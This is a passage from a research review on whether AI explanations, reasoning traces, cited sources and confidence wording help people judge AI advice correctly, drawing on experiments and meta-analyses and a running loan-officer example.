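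Palod and colleagues also cite experiments in which traces helped a model reach correct answers even though they made no sense, and others that found only a loose connection between a correct trace and a correct answer. An officer therefore can't be sure whether a recommendation is right or wrong by checking its trace for mistakes. Readers also don't seem to notice when an explanation is unfaithful. In a study by Sharma and colleagues, people who saw one kind of explanation at a time found answers with unfaithful explanations as trustworthy as answers with genuine ones.

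There is also no settled way to measure how faithful traces are. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* includes a framework for testing whether existing measures are reliable.

Even an unfaithful text can help readers check an answer, but whether people use it that way is a matter for experiments.

### Reasons that raise reliance on right and wrong answers

Kim and colleagues asked 308 people eight factual questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. An imaginary assistant called Theta answered each one, using responses the researchers had prepared with ChatGPT and Perplexity, an AI search engine. They varied whether Theta's answer was right, whether it came with an explanation, and whether it came with links to sources. Each person saw all eight combinations once, so Theta was right half the time, but the researchers didn't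 tell participants this. Participants could open the links but agreed not to search the web themselves.

The table shows how often people's final answers matched Theta's.

| | Answer only | Explanation | Sources | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theta right | 67.2% | 78.2% | 73.4% | 79.9% |
| Theta wrong | 78.2% | 82.8% | 68.2% | 76.9% |

People who saw only an answer agreed with Theta more often when it was wrong than when it was right. This happened because Kim and colleagues chose questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot had answered correctly, so the wrong answer was usually the more tempting one.

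When answers had no sources, adding an explanation increased people's agreement with right answers by 11 percentage points and with wrong answers by about 5. People rated the justification for wrong answers about as highly as the justification for right ones (5.51 and 5.52 out of 7). Explanations also made people less likely to want to ask a follow-up question. When Theta gave a wrong answer without sources, an explanation reduced the share who wanted to ask one from 65 to 28 percent.

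Asking for more explanation may not help much. In a smaller study by the same team, 16 people answered questions with ChatGPT and then tried again with prompts that asked it, for example, to explain step by step or to say why the answer might be wrong. They gave the same final answer in 44 of 47 second attempts. However, ChatGPT's first response was wrong in only 13 cases, so there was little room for improvement.

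*When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, a 2026 experiment, likewise found that explanations made people follow advice more without helping them spot mistakes. The 240 participants judged whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable, with advice from GPT-5.1 that was right 75 percent of the time. Written explanations raised accuracy by only about three percentage points, from 62 to 65 percent. The odds of a correct decision (the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong) rose by 16 percent, with a 95 percent range from no change to a 33 percent increase.

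The gain came from people following correct advice more often, 75 percent of the time with explanations compared with 70 percent without. Every group was less accurate than the AI alone, because when people overrode it, they were more than twice as likely to reject correct advice as to fix a mistake.

### Arguments for and against the answer

If an argument for an answer can persuade people that a wrong answer is right, an obvious remedy is to have the model argue against the answer too. Palod and colleagues tested these dual explanations on problems that most people couldn't solve. They showed people who had finished high school eight mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance exam for the Indian Institutes of Technology. Each problem came with an answer from DeepSeek R1, which produces a long reasoning trace before it answers. Half of the answers were wrong. Participants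 judged whether each answer was correct and earned 25 cents for each correct judgement.

Each of the five groups had 25 people. One group saw only R1's answers. Each of the other four also saw one type of explanation: R1's reasoning trace, a summary of the trace, a one-sided argument for the answer, or a dual explanation. A different model, DeepSeek V3, wrote the last two after R1 had answered. For the one-sided argument, it was instructed to explain why R1's answer was correct, even if it wasn't.

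The main measure is what Palod and colleagues call false trust:

False trust = wrong answers accepted ÷ all answers accepted

This is not the same as the share of wrong answers that people accept, which is closer to the usual meaning of over-reliance. But because exactly half of the answers were wrong, one figure gives the other:

Share of wrong answers accepted = false trust × share of all answers accepted ÷ 0.5

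The dual group accepted 57.3 percent of all answers, and 40.9 percent of those were wrong. Half of all answers were wrong, so the group accepted 0.409 × 0.573 ÷ 0.5, or 46.9 percent, of the wrong answers. The same calculation for the other groups gives the third column of this table.

| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | False trust | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
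| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% | 53.8% |
| One-sided argument | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% | 58.3% |
| Dual explanation | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% | 60.4% |
| Summary of trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% | 56.2% |
| Full trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% | 60.4% |

In the study by Palod and colleagues, false trust was highest in the group that saw only the answers, and all four kinds of text reduced it. These figures don't support their conclusion that traces and one-sided arguments increase false trust and that only dual explanations reduce it. In a footnote, they acknowledge the high figure for the answer-only group and suggest that people with little knowledge of the subject couldn't judge a bare answer.

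Dual explanations, summaries and traces all made people accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones, though the paper presents dual explanations as the only kind that did both. Traces increased acceptance of right answers by about 15 points and barely reduced acceptance of wrong ones, and people who saw them were exactly as accurate as people who saw dual explanations. These results are hard to reconcile with the claim that traces are "persuasive but not informative". That description better fits the one-sided arguments, which increased acceptance of both right and wrong answers, though the increase was larger for right ones.

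The false-trust measure is part of the problem. With traces, it fell from 47.3 to 41.9 percent because people accepted more right answers, even though they accepted as many wrong ones as before. The measure also depends on the AI's accuracy. Someone who accepted every answer in this experiment would have a false-trust rate of 50 percent, while an officer who accepted every recommendation from the bank's model would have a rate of 10 percent.

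The differences between groups in how often people accepted wrong answers could all be due to chance. Each group made only about 100 judgements of wrong answers. Going by the percentages, the dual group accepted 45 out of 96 and the answer-only group 52 out of 96. If all these judgements were independent, the 95 percent range for the difference would run from 21 points lower with dual explanations to 7 points higher. Even the widest gap, the 11 points between dual and one-sided explanations, has a range that includes zero. The evidence that traces helped people accept right answers is slightly stronger, with a range of about 2 to 28 points on the same assumption. The true ranges are probably wider, because one person's judgements tend to resemble each other. The paper's main text reports no significance tests.

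Dual explanations also have an inherent weakness because the model argues against the answer even when it is correct. For a calculus problem that R1 had solved correctly, the opposing argument listed possible mistakes, such as forgetting a factor of one half, without showing that R1 had made any. Such warnings could mislead people who would otherwise have judged correctly. People who said they knew the answer to a problem judged R1's answer correctly 80 percent of the time when they saw it alone and 62 percent of the time when they saw it with a dual explanation. Few people were in this group, so the difference may be due to chance. Among people who said they couldn't solve a problem, traces led to slightly more accurate judgments and slightly less false trust than dual explanations.

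Participants also said that 83 percent of the one-sided arguments had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer, compared with only 57 percent of the traces. Yet R1 had produced the traces itself, while the arguments came from a model that had no part in solving the problems. Participants accepted the answer 87 percent of the time when they found the trace helpful and 36 percent of the time when they didn't. However, they were asked about helpfulness after they had judged the answer, so some may have called a trace unhelpful because they had already rejected the answer.

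### Sources that people can check

Sources let readers verify a model's answer against something outside the model. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, sources without an explanation increased agreement with right answers by 6 points and reduced agreement with wrong ones by 10. Averaged over the model's right and wrong answers, participants were correct 52.6 percent of the time with sources alone, 51.5 percent with sources and an explanation, 47.7 percent with an explanation alone and 44.5 percent with neither. Adding an explanation to the sources raised agreement with wrong answers almost to its level with neither.

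Most participants (189 of 308) never opened a link to a source, while 45 opened at least one every time they could. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a link answered correctly 37 percent of the time, even though the linked pages were relevant and mostly accurate. Those who had links but didn't open them answered correctly 24 percent of the time. People who open links may be more careful in general, so the links may not explain the whole difference.

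People may also treat links as a sign of quality without reading the linked pages. Twenty-nine participants wrote that they had rejected answers because there were no sources. Judging answers this way would be unreliable when a chatbot cites irrelevant or invented pages, and Kim and colleagues saw both irrelevant and broken links when people used ChatGPT.

People check evidence more when they can open it without leaving the page. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) had 208 people use an AI fact-checker on eight claims, such as one that a windmill can never generate as much energy as it took to build. The AI gave a verdict and a certainty score. Participants could click to open two evidence documents on the same page, and then chose either to use the AI's verdict or to do more research. Sixty-four percent opened both documents for every claim, and only three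 people never opened any.

Some participants also saw an explanation of the verdict, and others an explanation of why the AI was more or less certain. Neither explanation significantly changed how often people used right or wrong verdicts. Overall, participants used 73 percent of the right verdicts and 36 percent of the wrong ones. But only 55 to 57 percent of people who had an explanation opened all the evidence, compared with 83 percent of those without one. Warren and colleagues suggest that these people often found the explanation, or one document, enough.

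These results look much better than Kim and colleagues', but the tasks were very different. Warren and colleagues' participants could choose to do more research without penalty, while Theta's users had to commit to an answer. A loan officer with many applications waiting can't postpone every doubtful decision either. Warren and colleagues also assured people that the evidence was reasonably reliable and kept the certainty score visible throughout.

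Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026), in *PaperTrail*, tested what happens when checking a language model's answer is possible but laborious. Their system breaks the answer and the scientific papers behind it into separate claims, then shows which of the answer's claims the papers support and which relevant claims the answer omits. Twenty-six researchers and engineers at NASA edited two model-drafted texts about missions to Mars, one with PaperTrail and the other with a simpler system that linked sentences to passages in the papers.

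PaperTrail lowered participants' trust in the language model, but they edited its text about as much as without it. Average trust was 3.68 out of 7 with PaperTrail and 4.22 with the simpler system. Martin-Boyle and colleagues measured reliance on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 meant that the participant had left the draft untouched. Reliance averaged 0.75 with PaperTrail and 0.73 with the simpler system.

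Lack of time is a likely reason. Participants had about 20 minutes for each task, more than half complained of time pressure, and one said they relied on the AI more because of it. Participants also found PaperTrail harder to use. The measure of reliance is also limited because it counts how many words people changed but not whether they fixed any errors. With only 26 people, the experiment could have missed a modest effect.

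In everyday use, people may have few sources to check. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) analysed 489,283 pairs of chatbot answers and user replies from conversations up to October 2025. Of the answers that made a claim users could check, 31.9 percent contained wording that appeared to invoke an outside authority, such as research or experts, but only 1.33 percent contained a web address. The gap is probably smaller than these figures suggest, because about a third of the sampled matches for such wording were false positives and the records had lost some of the sources that users may have seen on screen.

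Users asked for support or disputed the answer in 28.7 percent of these exchanges. The records don't include what people clicked on or looked up elsewhere, so users may have checked other answers without mentioning it. The rate is weak evidence of how many wrong answers they believed.

### Contradictions, gaps and a confident tone

People may be less likely to accept a wrong answer when its explanation contradicts itself. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, 3 of the 12 explanations for wrong answers did so. One stated that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave Brazil's population as 213 million and the continent's as about 430 million, which is roughly half. People agreed with the wrong answer 70 percent of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83 percent when it didn't. The researchers hadn't planted the contradictions, so the three questions where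 they occurred may have differed from the others in ways that also affected the result.

In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) had 800 people each read one piece of AI reasoning about whether the behaviour in a picture and a short text was morally acceptable. Some of the reasoning was sound, and the rest had a planted error, so that it skipped a necessary step, contradicted itself or invented a detail. Participants reported an error in 69 percent of cases where the reasoning contradicted itself and 66 percent where it invented a detail, but in only 39 percent where it skipped a step. They also reported errors in 16 percent of cases where the reasoning was sound.

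Missing steps were also the most common error when Park and colleagues examined texts that six models wrote without any such manipulation. GPT-5.2, one of the six, also served as the judge and found omissions in roughly 56 to 68 percent of the texts, though some of these may have been reasonable brevity. An omission would easily mislead the loan officer, because an assistant can recommend refusal over large debts without considering how long they will last, and its explanation will still contain no contradictions or invented facts.

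People who missed an error trusted the AI almost as much as people who had read sound reasoning (3.12 and 3.23 out of 7). Those who noticed the error rated their trust at 1.99 on average. People who agreed with the verdict were more likely to miss errors, but the experiment doesn't show which caused which. Agreeing with a verdict may make people read less carefully, but finding a mistake may also make them less willing to agree.

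The researchers also varied the tone by adding words such as "definitely" or "perhaps". Participants reported errors in 50 percent of cautious texts, 47 percent of neutral ones and 41 percent of confident ones. Tone made no significant difference to trust. These averages seem to include texts whose reasoning was sound. If so, a confident tone may have made people less willing to report any error, real or imagined, as well as less likely to notice real ones.

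If confident wording discourages scrutiny, expressions of doubt might encourage it. Warren and colleagues cite earlier work in which phrases such as "I'm not sure, but..." reduced over-reliance. Bo and colleagues tested several ways of discouraging reliance on language models, including marking the uncertain parts of an answer. According to Martin-Boyle and colleagues, these measures reduced over-reliance but often took up people's time and didn't reliably improve appropriate reliance. Like a low confidence score, an expression of doubt is useful only if it appears mainly with wrong answers.

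Explaining the source of a system's uncertainty is difficult. In the fact-checking study, the explanations of uncertainty showed where the evidence agreed or conflicted with the claim. For example, one verdict was that a claim about windmills was false "with 31% certainty", and the explanation listed evidence that raised this certainty and evidence that lowered it. Some participants used these explanations to decide when to trust the system less, but others found them contradictory and confusing.

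People also don't always react to visible disagreement. In the used-car experiment, some participants saw separate assessments based on the photographs and on the technical details, as well as the overall advice. They followed the overall advice more when the two assessments agreed, but disagreement didn't change their decisions. The researchers had set the advice to be right 75 percent of the time in both cases, so ignoring disagreement did no harm, but participants were wrong to treat agreement as a sign that the advice was more likely to be right.

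Biswas and Lin found that users in real conversations scrutinized answers slightly more when the model expressed doubt. The ratio of requests for support to acceptances was 1.10 times as high after uncertain answers as after other answers, and the ratio of disputes to acceptances was 1.04 times as high. Visible traces showed no consistent pattern. They were more strongly associated with disputes than with requests for support in one of the two collections of conversations, and the reverse was true in the other. Because the conversations already differed in topic, user and model, these comparisons can't show that doubt or a trace caused anyone to check.

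### When the model is nearly always right

Theta, the fact-checker and the selected answers from R1 were wrong half the time, and the used-car adviser was wrong a quarter of the time. Strong current models make far fewer mistakes on many everyday questions. Palod and colleagues chose a high error rate because an experiment with a nearly perfect AI would contain too few wrong answers to study. But the error rate also affects which explanation appears to work best.

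Suppose R1 had been right 95 percent of the time and people had accepted right and wrong answers at the same rates as before. They would have judged about 74 percent of answers correctly with traces (0.95 × 0.75 + 0.05 × 0.46) and 67 percent with dual explanations (0.95 × 0.677 + 0.05 × 0.531). Traces would have done clearly better instead of tying with dual explanations, because accepting right answers would have affected the total much more than rejecting wrong ones. Someone who accepted every answer would have judged 95 percent correctly. Dual explanations could still be the better choice if accepting one wrong answer does far more harm than rejecting several right ones.

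In practice, the acceptance rates would change, because people tend to stop checking a system that is nearly always right. Its remaining mistakes could also be harder to spot than the contradiction about Brazil. None of these experiments lasted long enough to show how people treat a model's reasons after a hundred good answers in a row.

The experiments also leave out much of the interaction that distinguishes a chatbot from a chart. An officer who knows about the house sale could tell the assistant and ask for a new recommendation. Theta's users could write follow-up questions but never saw a reply.

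## Whether explanation type matters across studies

Almost every type of explanation has helped people in some experiments and misled them in others. Meta-analyses look for a pattern by combining the results of many studies, giving more weight to the more precise ones. Because one experiment may count correct loan decisions and another correct diagnoses, they convert results to a common scale, such as the standardised mean difference:

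SMD = (average score with explanations − average score without) ÷ standard deviation of scores

Suppose loan officers' scores have a standard deviation of 5 correct decisions per 100 applications. A standardized mean difference (SMD) of 0.5, which researchers usually call medium, then means 2.5 more correct decisions per 100, and an SMD of 0.1 means 0.5 more. Some meta-analyses report Hedges' g, an SMD corrected for small samples.

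The measured effect of an explanation depends heavily on what it is compared with. Officers who see a model's recommendation and a chart explaining it may do better than officers with no AI because of the recommendation alone. To isolate the chart's effect, researchers have to compare officers who see both with officers who see only the recommendation.

### Explanations and trust

Atf and Lewis combined 90 studies and found an average correlation of about 0.20 between explainability and trust, which means explainability accounts for about 4 percent of the variation in trust. If both measures follow a bell curve, about 56 percent of people whose system is more explainable than average would also trust it more than average, compared with 50 percent if there were no relationship.

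The correlation also varies between studies. Atf and Lewis's estimate of this variation implies that the true correlation would be between about 0 and 0.37 in 95 percent of similar studies. They counted how many systems used dashboards, narratives or charts but didn't report a separate correlation for each, so their result doesn't show whether explanation type matters. It's also unclear exactly what they combined, because they describe 30 of the 90 studies as measuring trust through qualitative methods such as interviews and observation, which don't normally produce a correlation.

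A higher correlation with trust wouldn't necessarily be better. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a review of research on clinicians, cites two studies in which explanations of incorrect advice lowered clinicians' trust in the AI. That is the desired effect, but results like these would lower the correlation.

*Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025) compared pictures, rules and sentences as ways to explain a program that searches for the best settings for a task. In a sample of 213 people, trust was higher with explanations than without them but did not differ significantly among the three formats. In *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review of research with clinicians, explanations increased trust or confidence in 24 of 33 assessments. In one study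 the review mentions, trust varied considerably from one method to another.

### Explanations and correct decisions

*A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues, 2022) combined experiments from nine articles. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) used 33 studies from 27 articles. Both covered only classification tasks, such as deciding whether a review is fake, and measured the share of correct decisions. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) analysed 106 experiments from 74 papers, including tasks in which people wrote or designed something. It compared people working with an AI, with or without explanations, to people working alone and to whichever performed better alone, the people or the AI.

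| Meta-analysis | What it compares | Effect (95% range) | Results combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schemmer and colleagues | AI with explanations, against no AI | 0.59 (0.39 to 0.79) | 33 |
| Schemmer and colleagues | AI with explanations, against AI alone | 0.07 (−0.15 to 0.30) | 11 |
| Haag | AI with explanations, against no AI | 0.52 (0.28 to 0.76) | 38 |
| Haag | AI with explanations, against AI alone | 0.09 (0.01 to 0.16) | 68 |
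| Vaccaro and colleagues | Person with AI, against person alone | 0.64 (0.53 to 0.74) | 370 |
| Vaccaro and colleagues | Person with AI, against the better of the two | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) | 370 |

In the table's rows for Schemmer and colleagues and for Haag, "AI alone" means that people saw the AI's advice without an explanation. AI help clearly improves people's decisions, but explanations add very little. For the loan officers, an SMD of 0.09 would mean less than half an extra correct decision per 100 applications. The two meta-analyses of explanations classify confidence scores differently. Schemmer and colleagues counted them as explanations, while Haag treated advice with a confidence score as AI support without an explanation.

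Even the average benefit of 0.09 for explanations over AI advice alone may be too high. Haag rated each study's risk of bias, looking for problems such as missing details about how the researchers assigned people to groups, or the exclusion of many participants from the analysis. The benefit was 0.05 in low-risk studies, 0.11 in those that raised some concerns and 0.28 in high-risk ones. Without the high-risk studies, the average fell to 0.07, with a range of −0.01 to 0.15, so part of the evidence that explanations add to the benefit of AI advice depends on weak studies. In the comparison with no AI, the low-risk studies reported the larger benefit (0.62 against 0.37), so the evidence that AI advice helps doesn't depend on weak studies.

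Reviews that count positive and negative results can give different impressions if they use different baselines. The review of AI in medicine compared clinicians whose AI gave explanations with clinicians whose AI didn't. Performance improved in 5 of 13 studies, stayed the same in 6 and got worse in 2. The review of medical imaging reports better diagnostic performance in 23 of 34 studies, but mostly from comparing clinicians before and after they received help. One of its examples is a rise from 82.5 to 88.5 percent with "AI-assisted neurosurgical diagnosis" that included explanations, but the AI's diagnoses alone could have produced that gain.

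Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant difference between systems that gave explanations and systems that didn't. Whether people or the AI did better alone mattered more. When people were better, the combination outperformed both (g = 0.46), but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI (g = −0.54). In one set of experiments they cite, people classified birds correctly 81 percent of the time alone and 90 percent with an AI that was right 73 percent of the time. When the task was to spot fake hotel reviews, an equally accurate AI raised people's accuracy from 55 to 69 percent, but they were still less accurate than the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at deciding when to trust themselves.

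They conclude that researchers may wish to put less emphasis on explanations. But they recorded only whether an explanation was present, so their analysis doesn't compare types of explanation, such as charts, counterfactuals and similar cases. They also suspect that the effect of explanations depends on other factors, such as the kind of AI, but say they had too few studies to detect this.

### The averages for each type

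Haag compared three types of explanation. An earlier version of the research, *The Effect of Explainable AI-based Decision Support on Human Task Performance* (Haag, 2024), used the same types but covered only 14 papers. The table shows the benefit of each type over AI advice alone.

| Type | 2024 version | 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution | 0.06 (−0.05 to 0.18) | 0.11 (0.02 to 0.19) |
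| Examples | 0.18 (−0.43 to 0.80) | 0.07 (−0.14 to 0.27) |
| Counterfactuals | 0.17 (−0.04 to 0.39) | −0.02 (−0.26 to 0.21) |

The differences among explanation types were not significant in either version of Haag's analysis (p = 0.42 and p = 0.49). Feature attribution moved from last to first in the ranking as Haag added more studies, as one would expect if the differences were mostly noise.

In the 2026 version, only feature attribution had a significant benefit of its own. This doesn't show that it is better than the other two types, because its range is narrow enough to exclude zero while theirs are very wide. If we treat the estimates as independent, feature attribution's advantage over counterfactuals is 0.13, with a range of roughly −0.12 to 0.38. The top of that range is about four times the average benefit of explanations, so the data don't rule out a difference that would matter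 a great deal to a designer.

Haag found significant differences among explanation types when comparing AI support that included explanations with no support at all. But those differences could come from the AIs rather than the explanations. If experimenters paired counterfactuals with less accurate models, counterfactuals would look worse for that reason alone. Haag therefore doesn't treat this result as evidence about explanation type.

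### What people could learn from the experiments

Explanations may also have looked weak because most experiments gave people little chance to learn when the AI was reliable. Berger, Burton and colleagues made this argument in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2026), a reply to Vaccaro and colleagues. The reply appeared in September 2026 under a more cautious title, *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*.

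In the 74 papers reviewed, the typical experiment had one session, no practice and about 30 cases, and gave participants no feedback on whether their decisions were right. Only 10 of the papers included such feedback. Without it, a loan officer who sees a chart with every recommendation, for example, can't learn which charts tend to accompany wrong recommendations.

Berger and colleagues then reanalysed the results by whether people had received feedback and explanations. The numbers below compare people working with an AI to whichever did better alone, the people or the AI, as in the last row for Vaccaro and colleagues. A positive number means that people and AI together did better than either alone.

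| | No feedback | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| With explanations | −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11) | 0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48) |
| Without explanations | −0.14 (−0.40 to 0.10) | −0.02 (−0.41 to 0.28) |

Among systems with explanations, results were 0.60 higher with feedback, with a range of 0 to 0.94. Among systems without explanations, feedback made no clear difference. This fits the idea that people need feedback to learn how to use an explanation, but the evidence is limited. Only 24 of the 370 results, from five papers, involve both explanations and feedback, and no experiment varied feedback while keeping everything else the same. Berger and colleagues added other features of the experiments to the analysis one at a time to check whether they could explain the pattern, and the direction of the effect held. They still describe their results as correlational and call for experiments that vary feedback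 directly.

Another problem is that the 0.30 measures how well people did with the whole system, including the AI's advice, and not the benefit of explanations alone. In one of the five papers, by Bansal and colleagues, people did just as well with only a confidence score as with explanations. Another, *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues, 2020), tested rules as explanations for predictions about income and reoffending. The AI's predictions tended to help people, but the explanations added no further benefit.

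The type of explanation may not matter even when people get feedback. In an experiment by Silva and colleagues, participants saw the right answer after every question, but the type of explanation did not significantly affect their accuracy.

Berger and colleagues add that feedback is less useful when it is late or unreliable, or when people can't see the facts that predict the outcome. Lending has all three problems: outcomes arrive years later or never, an unexpected illness can make a good decision look bad, and the file may omit a relevant fact, such as a house sale.

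### How a difference between types could disappear

Haag concludes that explanation type "does not systematically affect human task performance" in classification tasks. That is reasonable if it means no type was reliably best. But a designer can't conclude from this that every type will produce the same result, because the averages could hide differences.

The categories are broad. Feature attribution includes bar charts for a single loan applicant, highlighted words, heat maps and charts of which inputs matter most in general. The counterfactual category includes Anchors rules, which Alufaisan and colleagues tested, although Haag calls them the logical opposite of counterfactuals. In the earlier meta-analysis by Schemmer and colleagues, those rules had the most negative effect compared with AI advice alone. The category's average of −0.02 therefore doesn't measure the effect of counterfactuals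 alone.

Haag's three categories don't cover explanations that show failures, diagnose failures or give reasons written by a language model. Haag also left out studies in which people saw explanations only after completing a task, as preparation for the next one. If explanations work mainly by teaching people about the system, the analysis excluded some of the experiments most likely to show that.

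Opposite effects can also cancel out when averaged across tasks. Suppose that showing people similar cases leads to four more correct decisions per 100 when they classify photographs and four fewer when they compare rows of figures, while highlights do the reverse. Across equal numbers of both tasks, each explanation type would have an average effect of zero. But on either task, people would make eight fewer correct decisions per 100 with the worse type than with the better one.

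Haag explains the lack of a difference similarly, using cognitive fit theory, which Iris Vessey proposed in 1991 to explain why graphs are better for some tasks and tables for others. According to the theory, people do better when the form of the information suits the task, because they don't have to translate it first. Haag cites a study of medical images in which explanations of why the AI had reached its answer took less effort and led to better performance than explanations of how it worked or what would change its output. In an investment task, however, explaining why the AI had reached its answer sometimes made decisions worse. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) also concludes that different tasks may need different kinds of support. But Haag didn't test whether fit predicts which type of explanation works, and without a way to judge fit in advance,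 the theory can account for almost any result afterwards.

If large benefits and harms often cancelled out, results would vary widely from one experiment to the next. In Haag's comparison with AI advice alone, about half of the variation was more than chance would produce, but this fell to 15 percent when Haag removed five unusual results out of 68. Most of the other experiments are consistent with a small effect of similar size. Small experiments are too imprecise to reveal moderate differences, and the five unusual results may be the cases in which the explanation mattered. Still, the evidence counts against the idea that explanations usually do a lot of good or harm and only appear weak on average.

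Finally, accuracy can hide changes in over-reliance and under-reliance, and Haag acknowledges that it gives only a partial view. An explanation's effect on accuracy also depends on which AI a study uses. Suppose an explanation persuades officers to switch to the model's answer in 6 more disagreements out of 30, without helping them tell good advice from bad. If the model is right in 20 of the 30, they will gain about four correct decisions and lose two, so the explanation will seem useful. If it is right in only 15, they will gain about three and lose three, and the same explanation will seem useless.

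### What would count as evidence

If explanation type matters, at least some types should still differ in their effects when researchers hold the task, the AI and the information constant. The maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues come close to this test. In large mazes, highlighting the route reduced over-reliance, but giving the same route as a list of directions did not. This is good evidence that the form of an explanation can matter, though it doesn't show that highlighting is better in general.

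Stronger evidence would come from experiments that test several explanation types on several tasks, with predictions made beforehand about which type suits which task. Many existing studies can't separate the effect of the type from the effect of the task. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), people rated how well they understood seven kinds of chart, with and without an explanation written by a language model. The written explanations raised average ratings for all seven by 0.19 to 0.53 points, and the gains did not differ significantly. But each kind of chart appeared in only one scenario, so if one had gained much more than the others, the study could not have shown whether the chart or the scenario was responsible.

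To show that explanation type doesn't matter, researchers would have to decide how large a difference would be important, then show that the real difference is almost certainly smaller. A p-value above 0.05 isn't enough. Researchers would need to test good and bad advice separately, on more than one task, and with people who had received enough feedback to learn how to use the explanations. Several such results would justify choosing the cheapest or most convenient type.

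Experiments of the usual size can't reliably detect small differences between explanation types. With 100 people per type, an experiment has an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of 0.40 standard deviations, which is more than four times the average benefit of explanations in Haag's meta-analysis. To have the same chance of detecting a difference of 0.10, it would need almost 1,600 people per type.

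## Designing explanations for appropriate reliance

No type of explanation has proved reliably better than the others, so a bank has to choose one for each audience, based on what those readers want to know and what they can do with the answer.

### Principles from Hoffman's group

Mueller and colleagues (2021) draw design principles from more than 40 years of research on explaining AI. One is to explain an output only when something triggers the need for an explanation. Loan officers rarely question a wrong recommendation that looks reasonable, so a lending system would need triggers that don't depend on their questions, such as an applicant from a group for which the model is often wrong.

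Mueller and colleagues also advise developers to build whole explanatory systems, because the first output of an explanation algorithm is rarely useful by itself. Users also need instructions, practice, comparisons and tools for exploring the system. Different types of explanation can serve different purposes. For instance, a set of similar examples can establish a pattern, and a pair of contrasting ones can show what makes the difference. But the types don't have to appear together. In the loan experiment by He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, people who saw five kinds of explanation on one dashboard over-relied on the AI more than people who saw none.

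To teach users where a system fails, the group suggests listing what users should learn and then finding contrasts that would teach it. For example, a bank may want loan officers to learn which refusals deserve a second look. It could show them two past borrowers with the same income, debt and model estimate of 0.75. One sold a house, cleared the debt and repaid the loan, while the other had no house to sell and defaulted. By comparing the two, officers can work out for themselves that the model has no input for house sales. The group wants to support this kind of self-explanation.

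Users may also need the same thing explained more than once. Officers who understand the point about house sales don't need a daily reminder, but they need a new explanation if the bank retrains the model.

According to Mueller and colleagues, nobody can know in the abstract whether an explanation will help with a particular job. They recommend involving the intended users from the start and testing the system in real work, where people use several systems at once. A loan officer, for example, has a credit report, the bank's own records and a queue of applications as well as the AI system. They are equally cautious about their own advice, warning that following established patterns doesn't guarantee success.

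### A procedure in five steps

A designer could turn these principles into five steps:

1. Name the question the user wants answered.
2. Choose a type of explanation that answers it.
3. Decide when the explanation appears.
4. Decide how the user can check the advice.
5. Measure over-reliance and under-reliance separately.

Users can have different questions about the same model and task. In Jin and colleagues' example of an AI that predicts house prices, someone selling a house may want to know how to raise its value, while an estate agent may want to know why the AI's price differs from their own. Jin and colleagues recommend that designers show users rough sketches of several types of explanation on cards and revise them together before anyone writes code, rather than going straight from a question to a type of explanation.

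*AI Transparency Paradox*, by Khanna, Wang and colleagues, shows why a single accuracy figure isn't enough to evaluate explanations. In the experiment, 257 medical students made 3,855 diagnostic decisions with AI advice. Explanations raised accuracy by 4.3 percentage points when the advice was right and lowered it by 4.6 points when it was wrong. With an AI that was right 90 percent of the time, overall accuracy would still rise by about 3.4 points (0.9 × 4.3 − 0.1 × 4.6), and the designer might never notice that people had become worse at catching the AI's mistakes.

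### The loan officer and the refused applicant

The procedure leads to different explanations for the officer and for the applicant, although both concern the same estimate of 0.75.

| Step | Loan officer | Refused applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Is this one of the applications that the model gets wrong? | Why did the bank refuse me, and what can I do about it? |
| Type | A diagnosis of known failures and a counterfactual | The main reason, a change that would help, and the data used |
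| When | In training, then on applications the model often misjudges | With the refusal |
| Check | Ask about facts the model doesn't have | Compare the data with their own records and ask for a review |
| Measure | How often officers accept right and wrong advice on old loans | Whether applicants know what to change, and whether they challenge wrong refusals |

During training, the officer could study how the model treats each input and see examples of its successes and failures. At work, most applications might come with only a recommendation and a confidence score. For an applicant with large debts, the screen could also show that the model doesn't take house sales into account, and that its estimate would be 0.35 if the applicant's debts were typical.

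These two pieces of information are more useful together, because the diagnosis gives the officer a question to ask and the counterfactual shows whether the answer could matter. If another applicant's estimate would stay above 0.40 even with a typical debt, the officer needn't ask about a house.

When a bank tests AI explanations on old loans, the test has to include information a loan officer could have found out, such as a note about a house sale. The bank should also decide in advance what would count as success. For example, it might require officers to reject more of the AI's wrong advice without rejecting much more of its right advice.

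A counterfactual explanation is more helpful to a rejected loan applicant than a diagnosis of the model's general failures, which the applicant can't use. But it helps only if it is faithful to the model and describes something the applicant can do. The bank could use a language model to word the letter, but the reasons should come from tests of the lending model. Since the lending model may change before the applicant reapplies, the letter should state how long the advice holds.

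The applicant may also be the only person who knows about the house sale. If the bank's letter names debt as the main reason for the decision and lists the data used, the applicant has a chance to notice what is missing and tell the bank, which can then correct a mistake the officer had no way of seeing.

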